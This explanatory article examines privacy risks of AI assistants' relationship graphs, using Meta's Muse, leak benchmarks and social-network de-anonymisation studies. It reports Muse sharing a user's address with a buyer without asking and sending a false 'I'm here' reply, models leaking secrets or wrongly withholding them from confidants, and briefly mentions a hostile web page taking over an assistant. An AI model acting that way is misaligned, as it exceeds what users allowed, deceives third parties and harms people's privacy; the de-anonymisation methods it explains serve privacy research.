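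If each memory entry linked to the message behind it, as entries in ChatGPT's exported data do, an assistant could flag an entry about Nina that came from a web page and not from Nina or Ana. This would catch the kind of sentence that companies have tried to plant. It would do less against an attacker with the control NebuSec achieved, who could alter the conversation as well as the memory.

### Is the graph worth more than the mailbox?

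A good objection to treating the relationship graph as a new target is that an intruder who has Ana's mailbox can give it to a language model and ask for a page on each person in it, including disputes and debts. Muse does much the same thing every hour. The mailbox is also more valuable to most criminals, because other services send their password resets there. NebuSec's full attack reached the credentials for connected accounts, so an intruder who used it could probably have had both the pages and the mail, and the pages would have saved perhaps an hour's work.

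The graph's small size, however, makes it easier to steal. If Ana has 300 contacts and each page runs to 300 words, the whole graph is 90,000 words, about the length of a novel and roughly half a megabyte of plain text. A mailbox with years of attachments can be thousands of times larger. A small file is quicker to copy and less likely to set off an alarm, and it is the sort of thing an infostealer collects along with other data.

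The assistant's interpretation of the graph helps a thief less than it first appears to. It saves the thief from working out who Greg is or why the night shifts matter, but language models have made that work easy for anyone. The thief also gets the assistant's mistakes, and the 800 is one of them if "N" is Nadia.

Information that people tell only the assistant is a stronger reason for concern. Ana typed her remark that Nina is "worn out" into a chat, so a search of her mail would not find it. A user who has never connected an email account may still have told the assistant about a brother's drinking or a friend's divorce, and the assistant may hold the only written record of it. Meta (2026) advertises that Muse can act on details a person "only mentioned once".

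The graph may also remain after the user disconnects their mailbox. Meta lets people disconnect a service at any time, but it does not promise in its announcement that Muse will then delete the notes it made from that service. If Ana disconnected her email in March, an intruder who got into Muse in April might be unable to reach Joel's message but still find the note about the loan, which Ana may not have thought to check for.

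The graph adds a good deal to a theft unless the thief also gets the mailbox, in which case it adds little. In the first stage of NebuSec's demonstration, for instance, the researchers had conversations and memories but not yet the account credentials. The objection also applies only to theft. An intruder who reads Ana's mail can learn a great deal about Nina, but reading it doesn't change the phone number that Ana's assistant gives her for Nina.

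### Which protections would have helped

Providers can offer four main technical protections. Muse already has two of them, isolation and approval prompts. The third is on-device processing, which keeps both the graph and the language model on the user's phone or computer. The fourth is encryption that the provider cannot undo because only the user holds the key, as in Meta's planned Muse Confidential VM.

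The table applies each protection to the cases above. Several answers are judgements, because nobody has repeated the attacks with a different design.

| Case | Isolation | Approval prompts | On-device processing | Encryption against the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NebuSec's hostile page | No, but the damage stayed with one user | No, Muse showed none | Probably not | No |
| Escape from the virtual machine | No, the flaw was in the isolation | No | Yes, there would be no shared server | Largely, for other users' data |
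| Bug-bounty flaw | No, but it would limit the damage to one user | Yes, if the user refuses | Unclear | Probably not |
| Malware on a Mac | No | For some actions, but not for reading | No | No |
| Theft of OpenClaw's files | No | No | No, the files were already on the device | No |
| Companies' planted entries | No | Only if the assistant asks before saving | No | No |

Encryption does badly in most rows because an assistant has to decrypt Nina's page to use it, and anyone who controls the assistant can then read the page too. The user's key gives no protection against a hostile web page that takes over the assistant, or against malware that acts as the user.

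It does protect against whoever controls the server. *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs* (2026), a talk at the Linux developer conference All Systems Go!, describes how such machines work. Intel and AMD processors have features that stop the host computer from reading the virtual machine's memory. In the proposed design, a separate service holds the key to the disk and releases it only after verifying the machine's identity. An intruder who escaped from one Muse machine to the server beneath would then be unable to read other users' data, and so would a dishonest employee. This covers only one row of the table, the one in which a single flaw could expose millions of graphs.

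Much depends on how Meta builds it. All Systems Go!'s *Running mutable OS images on Confidential VMs* (2026), another talk at the conference, warns that moving an existing system to a confidential machine often amounts to "security theater". Where the language model runs also matters. Sheasha writes that Muse sends limited data out of the user's machine for inference, the step in which the model produces an answer. If Ana asks what to buy Nina, the relevant parts of Nina's page presumably go with the question, and an encrypted machine does not protect text that has left it. Meta would have to protect the model's servers too, and its launch announcement does not explain how.

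On-device processing would avoid this problem and remove the central store. But it leaves each person's graph on a laptop or phone that no security team monitors, and infostealers already infect such devices. The OpenClaw user whose memory files were stolen had kept them on their own device. A thief who wanted a million graphs would have to infect a million devices, so on-device processing trades the risk of one very large theft for many small ones. For Nina, a small theft may be just as bad, particularly if the thief knows her.

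Approval prompts are the easiest of the four to implement, and could have stopped the bug-bounty attack if the user had denied the request. But they leave the decision about Nina's data to Ana, who may be focused on another task, such as booking a restaurant.

Storing less would limit what any thief could take. If the assistant deleted its record of the 800 loan once Nina had repaid it, no later intruder could find it there. Ana could no longer ask the assistant about the loan, but she would still have Joel's email. Zep and Mem0 keep such facts as history, which gives a thief a longer record of Nina's troubles.

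## Tests of whether assistants tell secrets to the wrong person

An assistant can also give away information it legitimately holds, even when nobody is trying to steal it. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse run his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment. Within a day, a stranger was standing outside his home at night. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse had agreed to sell the stranger a keyboard, arranged a pickup and given him Robb's address, all without Robb's knowledge.

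*Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the account Muse gave Robb afterwards. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm and messaged several times. At 9:27 Muse replied "Yep I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse told Robb that the false reply "is on me", but the apology is poor evidence of what went wrong, since language models will often apologise for whatever a user complains about.

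Meta and Robb disagree about permission. David Singleton of Meta wrote that in similar reports the company had always found that Muse followed direct instructions and "correctly asked for permission". He was describing other cases, however, and Robb says Muse did not ask him about the sale until the buyer was already there. *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, by Robb's account, a standing setting for Marketplace messages let Muse arrange the pickup, but he expected Muse to seek further approval before anyone visited. So Robb probably did authorise the replies, and Muse treated this as permission to share his address too. Most of the error still lies with the system. No setting can excuse the message saying he was home, and Meta says Muse checks with users before sensitive actions, which surely include sending a stranger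 to someone's home.

In October the security firm Claroc found a different leak. Muse users could share a chat through a web link made up of the chat's title and a random string of characters. Nobody could have guessed the string, but when someone opened a link, its full address went into a searchable dataset of web addresses people had looked up. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Claroc found more than 6,800 shared links with one query. The chats contained loan applications, bank transactions and a workplace vacation calendar, which presumably named colleagues who had no say in whether it was shared. The users had chosen to share their chats only with particular people, so the error was Meta's. Meta says it has shut the feature off.

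The chats leaked through an ordinary web engineering flaw, which a company can fix once. The case involving Robb's address is harder to fix because a language model selected what information to give to whom, and it does this again in every message.

### Invented people with known secrets

To measure how often an assistant tells a secret to the wrong person, researchers have to know every secret it holds and everyone entitled to hear each one. They can't know that about real people's mail, so *PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) uses invented people. The researchers started with a few character descriptions, had a language model work out plausible relationships, and added people until they had four communities with 48 members in all. Relationships have start and end dates, so a manager stops being someone's manager when that person changes jobs. A model then wrote nearly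 32,000 documents for these characters, including private and group conversations, blog posts, purchase histories and chats with an AI assistant.

The researchers planted secrets among the small talk. Each secret has content, a date and a list of confidants, the people the user chose to tell. In 209 of the 478 disclosures, the user told only an AI assistant.

The assistant under test answers messages in the user's name and style. Before each reply, its software searches the user's documents for passages close in meaning to the conversation and passes them to the language model. A second model plays someone the user knows and tries to draw out the secret over up to ten rounds, either by asking outright and persisting when the assistant deflects, or only by steering the conversation. In the paper's example, the user is planning a surprise 1980s party for a partner, Alex. The questioner chats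 about 80s music and later mentions Alex, and the assistant replies that Alex will love the theme of his party.

A reply counts as a leak only if it reveals the core of the secret explicitly and completely. Three other models judge this by majority vote. A human reviewer checked 100 conversations and agreed with the models' verdict on 93. In the other seven, the assistant had revealed part of the secret or given a strong hint.

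Without any instruction about privacy, the assistants leaked secrets in 15.8% of conversations on average. Direct questions led to leaks only slightly more often than steering did (16.3% against 15.3%). The small difference is worrying for ordinary use, because Ana's friends will often bring up topics close to a secret without meaning to.

The researchers then added an instruction to protect the user's secrets, and the average leakage rate fell to 5.1%. The paper's abstract compares this average with 26.6%, the rate for the worst model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, without the instruction. This makes the instruction look more effective than it was, since that model still leaked in 10.1% of conversations with the instruction. The table gives the results for direct questions.

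| Model | Leaks, no instruction | Leaks, with instruction | Wrongly withheld, no instruction | Wrongly withheld, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 6.1% | 1.4% | 20.2% | 22.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.7% | 0.5% | 33.7% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 19.3% | 6.8% | 49.3% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.6% | 10.1% | 62.0% | 32.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 14.6% | 18.1% | 45.8% | 35.7% |

The last two columns measure over-secrecy, in which the assistant withholds a secret from someone entitled to it. For example, Joel might ask when he will get his 800 back, and Ana's assistant might pretend never to have heard of a loan. Across both styles of questioning, this happened in 36% of conversations with confidants, and the instruction reduced it to 28%. The paper's explanation is that the instruction made the models pay attention to who was allowed to know. Gemini fits this explanation, because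 without the instruction it had the highest rates of both failures, so its problem was telling people apart rather than talking too much. GPT-5 Nano, which was already the most discreet model, does not fit, because the instruction raised its over-secrecy from 24% to 38% when the questioner only steered the conversation.

With or without the instruction, the software's search returned a document containing the secret in about 62% of turns in conversations with people who should not know it. The secret then stayed private only if the model left it out of its reply.

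Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also gave the models 322 snippets of conversation, half of them containing a secret, and asked which ones held anything confidential. No model missed more than one of the 161 secrets. They conclude that the models recognise secrets but fail to protect them. That is only part of the explanation. Before an assistant can talk to Joel about his own loan, it also has to work out who already knows about the loan, which is harder than recognising that it is a secret.

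### How small leaks add up

The questioner in PrivacyBench was trying to get the secret, so its rates are a poor guide to everyday correspondence. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested models when nobody was asking for secrets. The researchers work at FAIR, one of Meta's own AI laboratories, and published the study nearly ten months before Muse came out.

One test used ten invented people, each with about 147 remembered details on matters such as income, illness and divorce, and about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. For each task, the model received all of the person's details and wrote a message to the other party, such as the lender or landlord. On average, about seven of the details were necessary for the task and 84 did not belong in the message.

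GPT-5 decided what counted as a violation. It answered as three characters, one strict about privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned, and the researchers kept a label only when all the answers agreed. The violations are therefore things that GPT-5 expected even someone unconcerned about privacy to mind.

After five attempts at every task, GPT-5 had revealed 25% of the details at least once to someone who should not have seen them. Claude Sonnet 4 had revealed 44%, and Qwen3 32B 69%. GPT-4o revealed the least, at 15%, but its messages included only 44% of the details the tasks required. No model included more than 59% of the required details. In the published examples, a landlord learns that the user's nursing licence was suspended, and a benefits coordinator receives the case number of the user's divorce.

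Models often chose the right subject but the wrong details within it. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the financial details it should have, but over five attempts it also revealed 14% of those it should have withheld. It did worse with relationship details when writing to the facilitator of a support group. It included only 25% of the relevant ones in an average attempt, and over five attempts it revealed 25% of those it should have withheld.

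GPT-5 wrongly revealed 0.1% of details after one task and 9.6% after 40. Running each task five times raised the figure to 25.1%. The same prompt produced different leaks on different runs, so one trial without a leak is weak evidence of how an assistant will behave next time.

If a fact has a probability p of slipping into any one message, the probability that it has slipped out at least once after n messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose Ana's assistant sends one message a day to somebody who should not hear about the loan of 800, and p is 0.1%. The chance that the loan stays secret for a year is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 0.69, so there is a 31% chance that it gets out. At ten messages a day, the chance is 97%.

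The formula assumes that every message carries the same independent risk, but GPT-5's results show otherwise. If each detail had a 9.6% chance of leaking in each run through the 40 tasks, five runs would have exposed 40% of the details. The actual figure was 25%, because some details leak repeatedly while others hardly ever do. The formula therefore overstates the risk that an average fact will leak. It may understate the risk for a debt, since money comes up in so many messages.

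Both benchmarks used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well leak less. In one comparison, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that a model trained to reason before answering committed fewer violations than its ordinary version and left out hardly any more of the necessary details. But later tests still found frequent leaks. *CI-Work*, by Fu, Qin and colleagues, had AI agents carry out simulated office tasks and found violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9%, depending on the model. The *FORGETMENOT* audit found Gemini emailing remembered details to outsiders in the summer of 2026.

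*Privacy Collapse* reports that further training for helpfulness can weaken a model's ability to tell necessary memories from inappropriate ones. In its example, a model brings up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that trains its assistant to be more forthcoming could make it less discreet without noticing, unless it tests for both qualities.

### Why a "private" label is not enough

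Under contextual integrity, whether Ana's assistant should mention the loan of 800 depends on whom it is talking to. If the assistant marked the loan as private, it would have to keep quiet about it even with Joel, who lent the money. Without the mark, it could mention the loan to Greg. The right answer can also change with time. Alex's party stops being a secret on the night it happens, and a brother-in-law may stop being a confidant after a divorce.

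PrivacyBench's list of confidants for each secret is better than a label, but somebody has to write the list, and the right answer is often disputed. In an average CIMemories task, about 56 of the 147 details had no agreed label, either because GPT-5's three characters disagreed or because GPT-5 was unsure. CIMemories left these details out of its scores, but a real assistant still has to decide whether to mention them. Nina's night shifts are probably one of them, because mentioning them would be harmless with most of Ana's friends but awkward with a few.

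Labels also attach to stored facts, but an assistant can reveal a fact without stating it. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (Salha-Galvan and Xu, 2026) uses the term behavioural leakage for what other people can learn from an assistant's personalised choices. If Ana's assistant is arranging a lunch for Nina and Greg and proposes only the cheapest places, Greg may guess why. The paper also describes leaks from combinations of harmless pieces of information, such as a calendar entry, an old conversation and a recommendation that together reveal a course of medical treatment. PrivacyBench and CIMemories count only explicit statements, so their scores miss these leaks.

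### Remedies and their costs

An assistant cannot repeat information it hasn't stored, so some researchers want rules about what it should never store. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 146 people about times they had wanted an AI to forget something, and sorted the 179 incidents into 15 categories. Some of these categories, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences, are not on the usual lists of sensitive data. The researchers then built FENCE, a filter between the conversation and the memory. The user picks categories once, and when a conversation touches on one of them, nothing from that conversation enters memory unless the user makes an exception. The assistant can still use the information in its answer.

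FENCE addresses a limitation of the temporary chats in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. These chats stay out of memory, but the user has to choose one before starting, and people often realise only afterwards that they have said too much. Fifteen people tried FENCE and described it as more usable and trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards. This result is encouraging, but the study was small and measured how people felt about the tool.

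Filtering memory this way also removes useful information. If Ana mentions Nina's exhaustion while choosing her a birthday present, the assistant may forget the present too. The filter's categories come from what users regretted telling an AI about, and Nina might choose others. A filter on memory also wouldn't be enough for an assistant that can search Ana's mail. The assistants in PrivacyBench worked directly from the user's documents, and a similar assistant could find Joel's email even if it had never made a note of the loan.

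Expiry is a gentler rule, and CIMemories offers some evidence for it. When Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of necessary details constant and gradually added inappropriate ones, GPT-5's violations rose steadily, while the share of necessary details it included stayed the same. Removing facts that nobody needs any more should therefore reduce leaks without making the assistant's work worse. However, the researchers had labels showing which details each task needed, whereas an assistant would have to guess what Ana will ask next year. If it deleted everything after six months, it would lose a dinner guest's nut allergy as well as Nina's debt. It would do better to delete a debt once it is repaid and keep an allergy indefinitely, but it would then have to judge correctly what sort of fact each one is.

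Turning off a connection does not remove the need for shared information to expire. Sataua reports that users of OpenAI's new always-on agents, called dots, can stop them sharing memory with ChatGPT, but must separately request deletion of what an agent has already received.

A more ambitious remedy is to keep separate memories for separate settings, so that the model writing to Greg never receives anything from Ana's family. This would address the weakness in PrivacyBench's search, which repeatedly retrieved secrets and left the model to withhold them. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) and *Authorization Before Context* (2026) both propose this kind of separation, based on the audience. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) examines a milder change, which groups the model's memories by subject instead of giving them as one flat list. Grouping alone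 seems unlikely to be enough, given that the financial details GPT-5 leaked to a financial aid office were in the right group but still should not have been shared.

Strict separation would make assistants noticeably less useful. An assistant that kept Ana's work travel apart from her family's health could not tell her where she was when her mother was last in hospital. People also belong to more than one setting. If Greg turned out to be Ana's neighbour as well as Nina's boss, it would be unclear which memory the software should open when he wrote about a parking space.

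The remaining option is to check each message before it goes out. The simplest check is an instruction to the model, but results differed between the two benchmarks. In PrivacyBench, an instruction cut leaks by two-thirds and also made most of the assistants more open with confidants, although Kimi K2 leaked more under direct questioning. In CIMemories, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's violations only by making it include less of everything. The results probably differ because keeping one secret in a conversation is easier than picking seven details out of 147 for a loan application. Ana's assistant would have to do both.

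A separate program could check each finished message for information its recipient shouldn't have. If it caught nine leaks in ten, the chance of the 800 getting out within a year, at one message a day, would fall from 31% to under 4%. The program would use more computing power, miss most of what a reader could infer, and sometimes block a message Joel was entitled to receive.

The assistant can also ask its user. After the buyer left, Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him first. That rule would have prevented the visit, but it means Robb has to do some of the haggling he had hoped to avoid.

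## What social ties reveal when names are removed or a person never joined

Every leak in those tests disclosed a fact about someone the recipient could identify. Companies that want to learn from personal records without exposing anyone usually start by removing names, as Meta's instructions require before Muse agents share lessons. This is poor protection for records of relationships, because the pattern of who knows whom can identify people by itself. The pattern can also reveal facts about non-users that nobody recorded.

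### Matching a nameless network to a named one

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009), in *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, were the first to show on a large scale, with real networks, that people can be identified from their social ties after their names are removed. They assume an attacker who has one network without names, such as the call records a phone company might release to researchers, and another with names, which could come from friend lists on a public website. Some people appear in both, and the attacker tries to identify the nameless ones from the links alone, which privacy researchers call re-identification.

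The attacker starts with seeds, a few people they can already place in both networks. Seeds are not hard to get, because a member of the network knows their own friends and a stolen phone holds a log of its owner's calls. Software then works outwards from the seeds.

In a six-person example, Ana is friends with Nina, Joel and Priya on a public website. Nina is also friends with Joel and Greg, and Omar is friends with Greg and Priya. A phone company publishes the calls among the same six people, with numbers in place of names. Person 1 talks to 2, 3 and 5. Person 3 also talks to 2 and 4, and person 6 talks to 4 and 5. The attacker already knows that person 1 is Ana and person 2 is Joel.

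To find Nina, the software gives each remaining numbered person a score. It counts the person's links to people already matched to Nina's friends, then divides by the square root of the person's total links. The division keeps people with very many links from always scoring highest. Person 3 talks to both Ana and Joel and has three links, so the score is 2/√3, or 1.15. Person 5 talks to Ana and has two links, which gives 1/√2, or 0.71. Persons 4 and 6 score zero.

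The highest score may still be a poor guess if the runner-up is nearly as good. Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore measure how far the best score stands out, using a quantity they call eccentricity:

eccentricity = (best score − second-best score) / standard deviation of all the scores

For Nina this is 0.447/0.492, or 0.91. If the attacker has set the threshold at 0.5, the software accepts the match. The table shows four attempts.

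| Person to place | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Score of 5 | Score of 6 | Eccentricity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 0.58 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.40 | No match yet |
| Nina | 1.15 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.91 | Nina is 3 |
| Greg | Taken | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 2.12 | Greg is 4 |
| Priya again | Taken | Taken | 0.71 | 0 | 2.00 | Priya is 5 |

The software puts off matching Priya because persons 3 and 5 both talk to Ana and have almost the same score. Once it has matched Nina, it can match Greg, who knows neither Ana nor Joel and would have scored zero against everyone at the start. Priya is then easy to match, and Omar must be person 6. Before accepting any match, the software also runs the comparison backwards, from the number to the names, and rejects the match if the result is a different person.

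In tests on pairs of networks with more than 100,000 people each, the matching process usually stalled after a few dozen matches if the attacker had fewer than about 15 seeds, and nearly always spread through the network if the attacker had more than about 45. Narayanan and Shmatikov warn that these numbers depend heavily on the network. *An Automated Social Graph De-anonymization Technique* (2014) later described a method that learns from a handful of seeds and has no such threshold.

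The main test used 3.3 million Flickr accounts as the named network and 224,000 Twitter accounts as the nameless one, with 150 seeds. The researchers checked the results against about 27,000 pairs of accounts that they had matched separately by username or real name. The algorithm got 30.8% of these pairs right and 12.1% wrong, and left 57% unmatched.

The paper sums this up as re-identifying a third of the users "with only a 12% error rate", but the error rate (12.1%) is a share of everyone the researchers could check. Of the matches the algorithm made, 28% were wrong. All these figures give extra weight to people with many links.

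In 41% of the wrong matches, however, the algorithm had picked someone directly linked to the right person, so an attacker with a few other clues could often identify the right person by hand. The relationships of people who used both services overlapped by less than 15%, and networks that overlap more should be easier to match. The researchers acknowledge, though, that people who keep a distinctive username across two websites may not be typical.

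### Picking out a partner from a list of friends

Links can also show what kind of relationship two people have. In *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties* (2013), Backstrom, who worked at Facebook, and Kleinberg studied about 1.3 million Facebook users who had declared a spouse or partner. They hid the partner's identity and tried to recover it from the links among the user's friends. The obvious guess, the friend with whom the user has the most mutual friends (a count that network researchers call embeddedness), was right for 24.7% of users.

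It fails because of places like offices and colleges, where everyone knows everyone. A colleague may share forty friends with Ana, all from the same office. Her partner may share fewer, but they come from different parts of her life and mostly don't know each other. Backstrom and Kleinberg turned this into a measure called dispersion. For a user u and a friend v,

disp(u, v) = Σ d(s, t)

where the sum covers every pair of mutual friends s and t. The value of d(s, t) is 1 if s and t are not friends and have no friend in common within u's circle apart from u and v. Otherwise it is 0.

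Suppose Ana has seven friends on Facebook. Priya, Tom, Lena and Kim work with her and all know each other. Her partner, Sam, is friends with Priya, Tom and Nina, and Nina also knows Joel. Ana and Sam's three mutual friends form three pairs. Priya and Tom are friends, so their pair counts for 0. Nina knows neither of them and shares no friends with them except Ana and Sam, so the two pairs that include her count for 1 each, and Sam's dispersion is 2. Dividing by the number of mutual friends gives a normalised dispersion of 2/3.

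| Ana's friend | Mutual friends | Embeddedness | Dispersion | Normalised dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Tom, Lena, Kim, Sam | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tom | Priya, Lena, Kim, Sam | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lena | Priya, Tom, Kim | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kim | Priya, Tom, Lena | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sam | Priya, Tom, Nina | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Nina | Sam, Joel | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Joel | Nina | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Embeddedness would pick Priya or Tom, while dispersion would pick Sam. In the Facebook data, normalised dispersion found the partner 48.0% of the time. A refined version, which gives more weight to mutual friends with high scores, reached 50.6% overall and 60.7% for married users. Random guessing would have been right at most 2% of the time, since everyone in the sample had at least 50 friends. Adding messages, shared photos, profile visits and other activity raised the figure to 70.5%.

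The task was easier than it may sound, because the researchers already knew that each user had a partner among their friends. Telling whether someone had a partner at all was much harder. Links alone gave the right answer for 61.6% of users, barely better than the 59.8% from always guessing that they had one. Relatives can also score highly, like Nina, who came second in the table. For married users, the top-ranked friend was either the spouse or a family member over 75% of the time.

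The same measure also weakly predicted changes in relationship status. People who listed themselves as "in a relationship" were more likely to be listed as single 60 days later if the refined measure had failed to find their partner. For relationships up to a year old, the probability was roughly 50% higher than when the measure had found the partner.

Ana tells her assistant about Sam, so it doesn't need the dispersion formula to learn about him. Dispersion matters if someone removes the names and labels from her relationship graph but keeps the links. Sam's position in the graph would probably still identify him, provided that the graph records which of Ana's contacts know each other, as Muse's notes on groups partly do.

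### People who never joined

*Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014) explains how a service can build a shadow profile, a set of information about someone who has never signed up. When users upload their contact lists, the service can see which email addresses have no account. If one of these addresses appears on many lists, the service can infer details such as the person's home town, age and gender from the users who listed it.

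Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, used data from Friendster, a defunct social network, to test whether two sensitive traits, relationship status and sexual orientation, could be inferred for people without accounts from what their contacts had disclosed. He retraced the network's growth and found that the inferences improved as more people joined and as members shared more of their contact lists, with each factor multiplying the effect of the other.

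Weak hints from several friends can add up to a fairly strong one about a person who provided none of them. Suppose half of all people have some trait, and each of Nina's friends has a 60% chance of matching her on it. One friend with the trait raises the estimate for Nina from 50% to only 60%. If the service knows ten of her friends and eight have the trait, the odds that she has it too are (0.6/0.4)⁸⁻², or about 11 to 1, which is a probability of 92%. The real figure would be lower, because friends resemble each other and so don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

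Garcia showed that a social network could build such profiles, though Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* notes that this does not mean any network does. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, also deduced a substantial proportion of the relationships between non-members by combining the ties among members with members' email contacts outside the network.

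A striking claim about non-users comes from Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017). *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* reports that a person's social ties alone can supply 95% of the "potential predictive accuracy" for that person. This figure needs careful interpretation because "potential predictive accuracy" means the best accuracy that any method could achieve in guessing a person's next word. The researchers estimated that limit by studying 927 Twitter users and the 15 people each user mentioned most. They did not predict anyone's posts or opinions.

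The estimate rests on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the entropy is h, guessing the next word is as hard as choosing among 2ʰ equally likely words. A typical user had an entropy of about 6.6 bits, equivalent to choosing among roughly 97 words, although people on Twitter use about 5,000. Bagrow and colleagues calculated that a perfect method with access to a user's past posts could guess the next word about 53% of the time. Posts from eight or nine contacts, without any from the user, gave about the same ceiling. Extending the trend to an unlimited number of contacts gave a ceiling of 60.8% without the user's own posts, which is 95% of the 64.0% ceiling with them.

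Most of the 95% comes from ordinary English and topics everyone was discussing. When the researchers replaced the real contacts with unrelated users, the ceiling still approached 51.2%, which is 80% of 64.0%. Real friends add about 10 percentage points. The people studied were themselves on Twitter, and their contacts were partly talking to them, so if Nina had never joined, her friends' posts would probably contain less about her. The study is good evidence that friends' writing carries information about a person, but weak evidence that a company could profile someone who never joined.

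A relationship graph often makes such inference unnecessary. The assistant reads about Nina's night shifts in her own text to her sister, so it doesn't have to estimate her working hours from those of ten friends. It would need statistical methods mainly to fill in what nobody had mentioned. Contact lists yield rough guesses about many non-users, whereas an assistant may hold detailed information about a few, partly in their own words.

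### Recognising people by their habits and their prose

Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, tested whether regularly changing every name in a record prevents old and new records from being connected. They used 35 weeks of phone records from 43,606 people, which showed who called or texted whom, when, and how long the calls lasted, but not what anyone said. Each person had a different pseudonym in every graph where they appeared, so an attacker could not use the pseudonyms to match people across graphs.

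The researchers trained a neural network to convert a person's week of calls and texts into a list of numbers, with similar lists for different weeks from the same person and dissimilar lists for different people. An attacker who has a known person's week converts it the same way, compares the result with the lists for all 43,606 people in the anonymous records, and picks the closest. The person is identified if that match is correct.

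The method identified the right person 14.7% of the time when the attacker had only that person's direct interactions. This rose to 52.4% when the attacker could also see the interactions of the person's contacts, and going another step outwards added only about four percentage points. After 20 weeks, the method still identified 24% of people from their own and their contacts' interactions. In a different dataset, of Bluetooth signals between nearby phones, direct interactions alone identified the right person 26% of the time, but the task was much easier because there were only a little over 500 people to choose from.

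Those attacks need tidy records of who contacted whom. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works from ordinary prose instead. A language model extracts details that could help identify the writer, the software searches for candidates whose text is close in meaning, and a model reasons about the best candidates to confirm or reject each match. In the same paper, an agent with full internet access identified users of the forum Hacker News and participants in Anthropic's AI-led interviews from pseudonymous profiles and conversations alone. It made few false matches and did work that would have taken a human investigator hours.

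Muse's pages are also prose. If Nina's name were deleted, her page might still describe a woman who works nights for a man she can't refuse, confides in her sister and may owe someone 800. Earlier methods could do little with such a paragraph, but Lermen and colleagues' software is designed to use this kind of material.

### What one user's graph exposes

Ana's relationship graph covers only the people around her, which limits the structural attacks. Narayanan and Shmatikov's method needs a large network to spread through, and in her graph it would run out of people almost at once. The gap between 14.7% and 52.4% in the phone records is a rough indication of how much an attacker loses without the contacts' own data.

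A relationship graph does reveal a little more than a phone log, though. Ana's call log would show that she talks to Nina but nothing about Greg. Her assistant has read Nina's text, so its graph also includes the tie between Nina and Greg. How much this helps an attacker would depend on how often people write to Ana about each other, which nobody seems to have measured.

Somebody who knows Nina is best placed to recognise her in a copy of Ana's graph with the names removed. Her boss, Greg, wouldn't need an algorithm to work out which of his employees had complained to her sister about being on nights again. Studies of re-identification are usually about a stranger with a large database, but a stranger may have no use for Nina's name, whereas Greg could respond to the complaint by changing her shifts.

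### Are Meta's shared lessons at risk?

Lessons on matters such as when to send reminders contain no social ties, so the methods from 2009 and 2022 don't apply to them. The danger is in lessons that still recount someone's story after the names are removed.

Each detail in a story shrinks the group of people it could be about. A lesson drawn from Ana's conversations might mention that a user's sister works nights and owes money to a friend of the user. If a third of Muse's four million users have a sister, one in ten of those sisters works nights, and one in fifty of that group owes money to a friend of the user, only about 2,700 users fit. If the lesson also mentions a town where one in 500 of them lives, about five are left, and a language model with internet access could look into all five. These fractions are invented and the details would not be independent, but any realistic fractions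 would shrink the group about this fast. None of the details is a person's name, so an agent told to remove identifying information might leave them in.

Meta has no need to re-identify anyone from the lessons while it can read the machines that hold the original pages. That would change once users have the encryption Meta has promised, because the lessons would then be one of the few ways to learn what is on a machine. If lessons from the same machine arrived with a common label, even lessons that reveal little on their own could add up to a profile over a year. It isn't known whether Meta attaches such a label, or whether encrypted machines will share lessons at all.

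Meta could remove most of the risk with a fairly simple rule that discards any lesson reported independently by fewer than, say, a thousand machines. The rule would filter out the story of the two sisters, while advice about evening reminders would easily pass. Meta would also discard some unusual but useful lessons, which seems a small loss.

### If the pages were pooled

Nina's position would change much more if someone combined many users' pages, whether an intruder who had escaped from one machine or Meta itself after a policy change.

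The graphs would cover more people than the assistant's users. *Detrimental network effects in privacy* (Houssiau, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2023) calculates how many people a data collection reaches through their contacts. Someone who doesn't use the assistant stays out of the graphs only if nobody who knows them uses it. If a share p of a large population uses the assistant, and the users are a random sample, a person with d contacts has a chance of about 1 − (1 − p)ᵈ of appearing in at least one graph.

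Houssiau and colleagues tested their model on Cambridge Analytica, a British company that collected Facebook data through an app that also took information about its users' friends. The model estimates that the company reached 68.0 million profiles in the United States through 270,000 installations, or about 250 profiles per installation. This is close to Facebook's figure of 70.6 million, although it is only one case. The chance of exposure rose with the number of Facebook friends, from 12.3% for someone with 100 to 48.2% for someone with 500.

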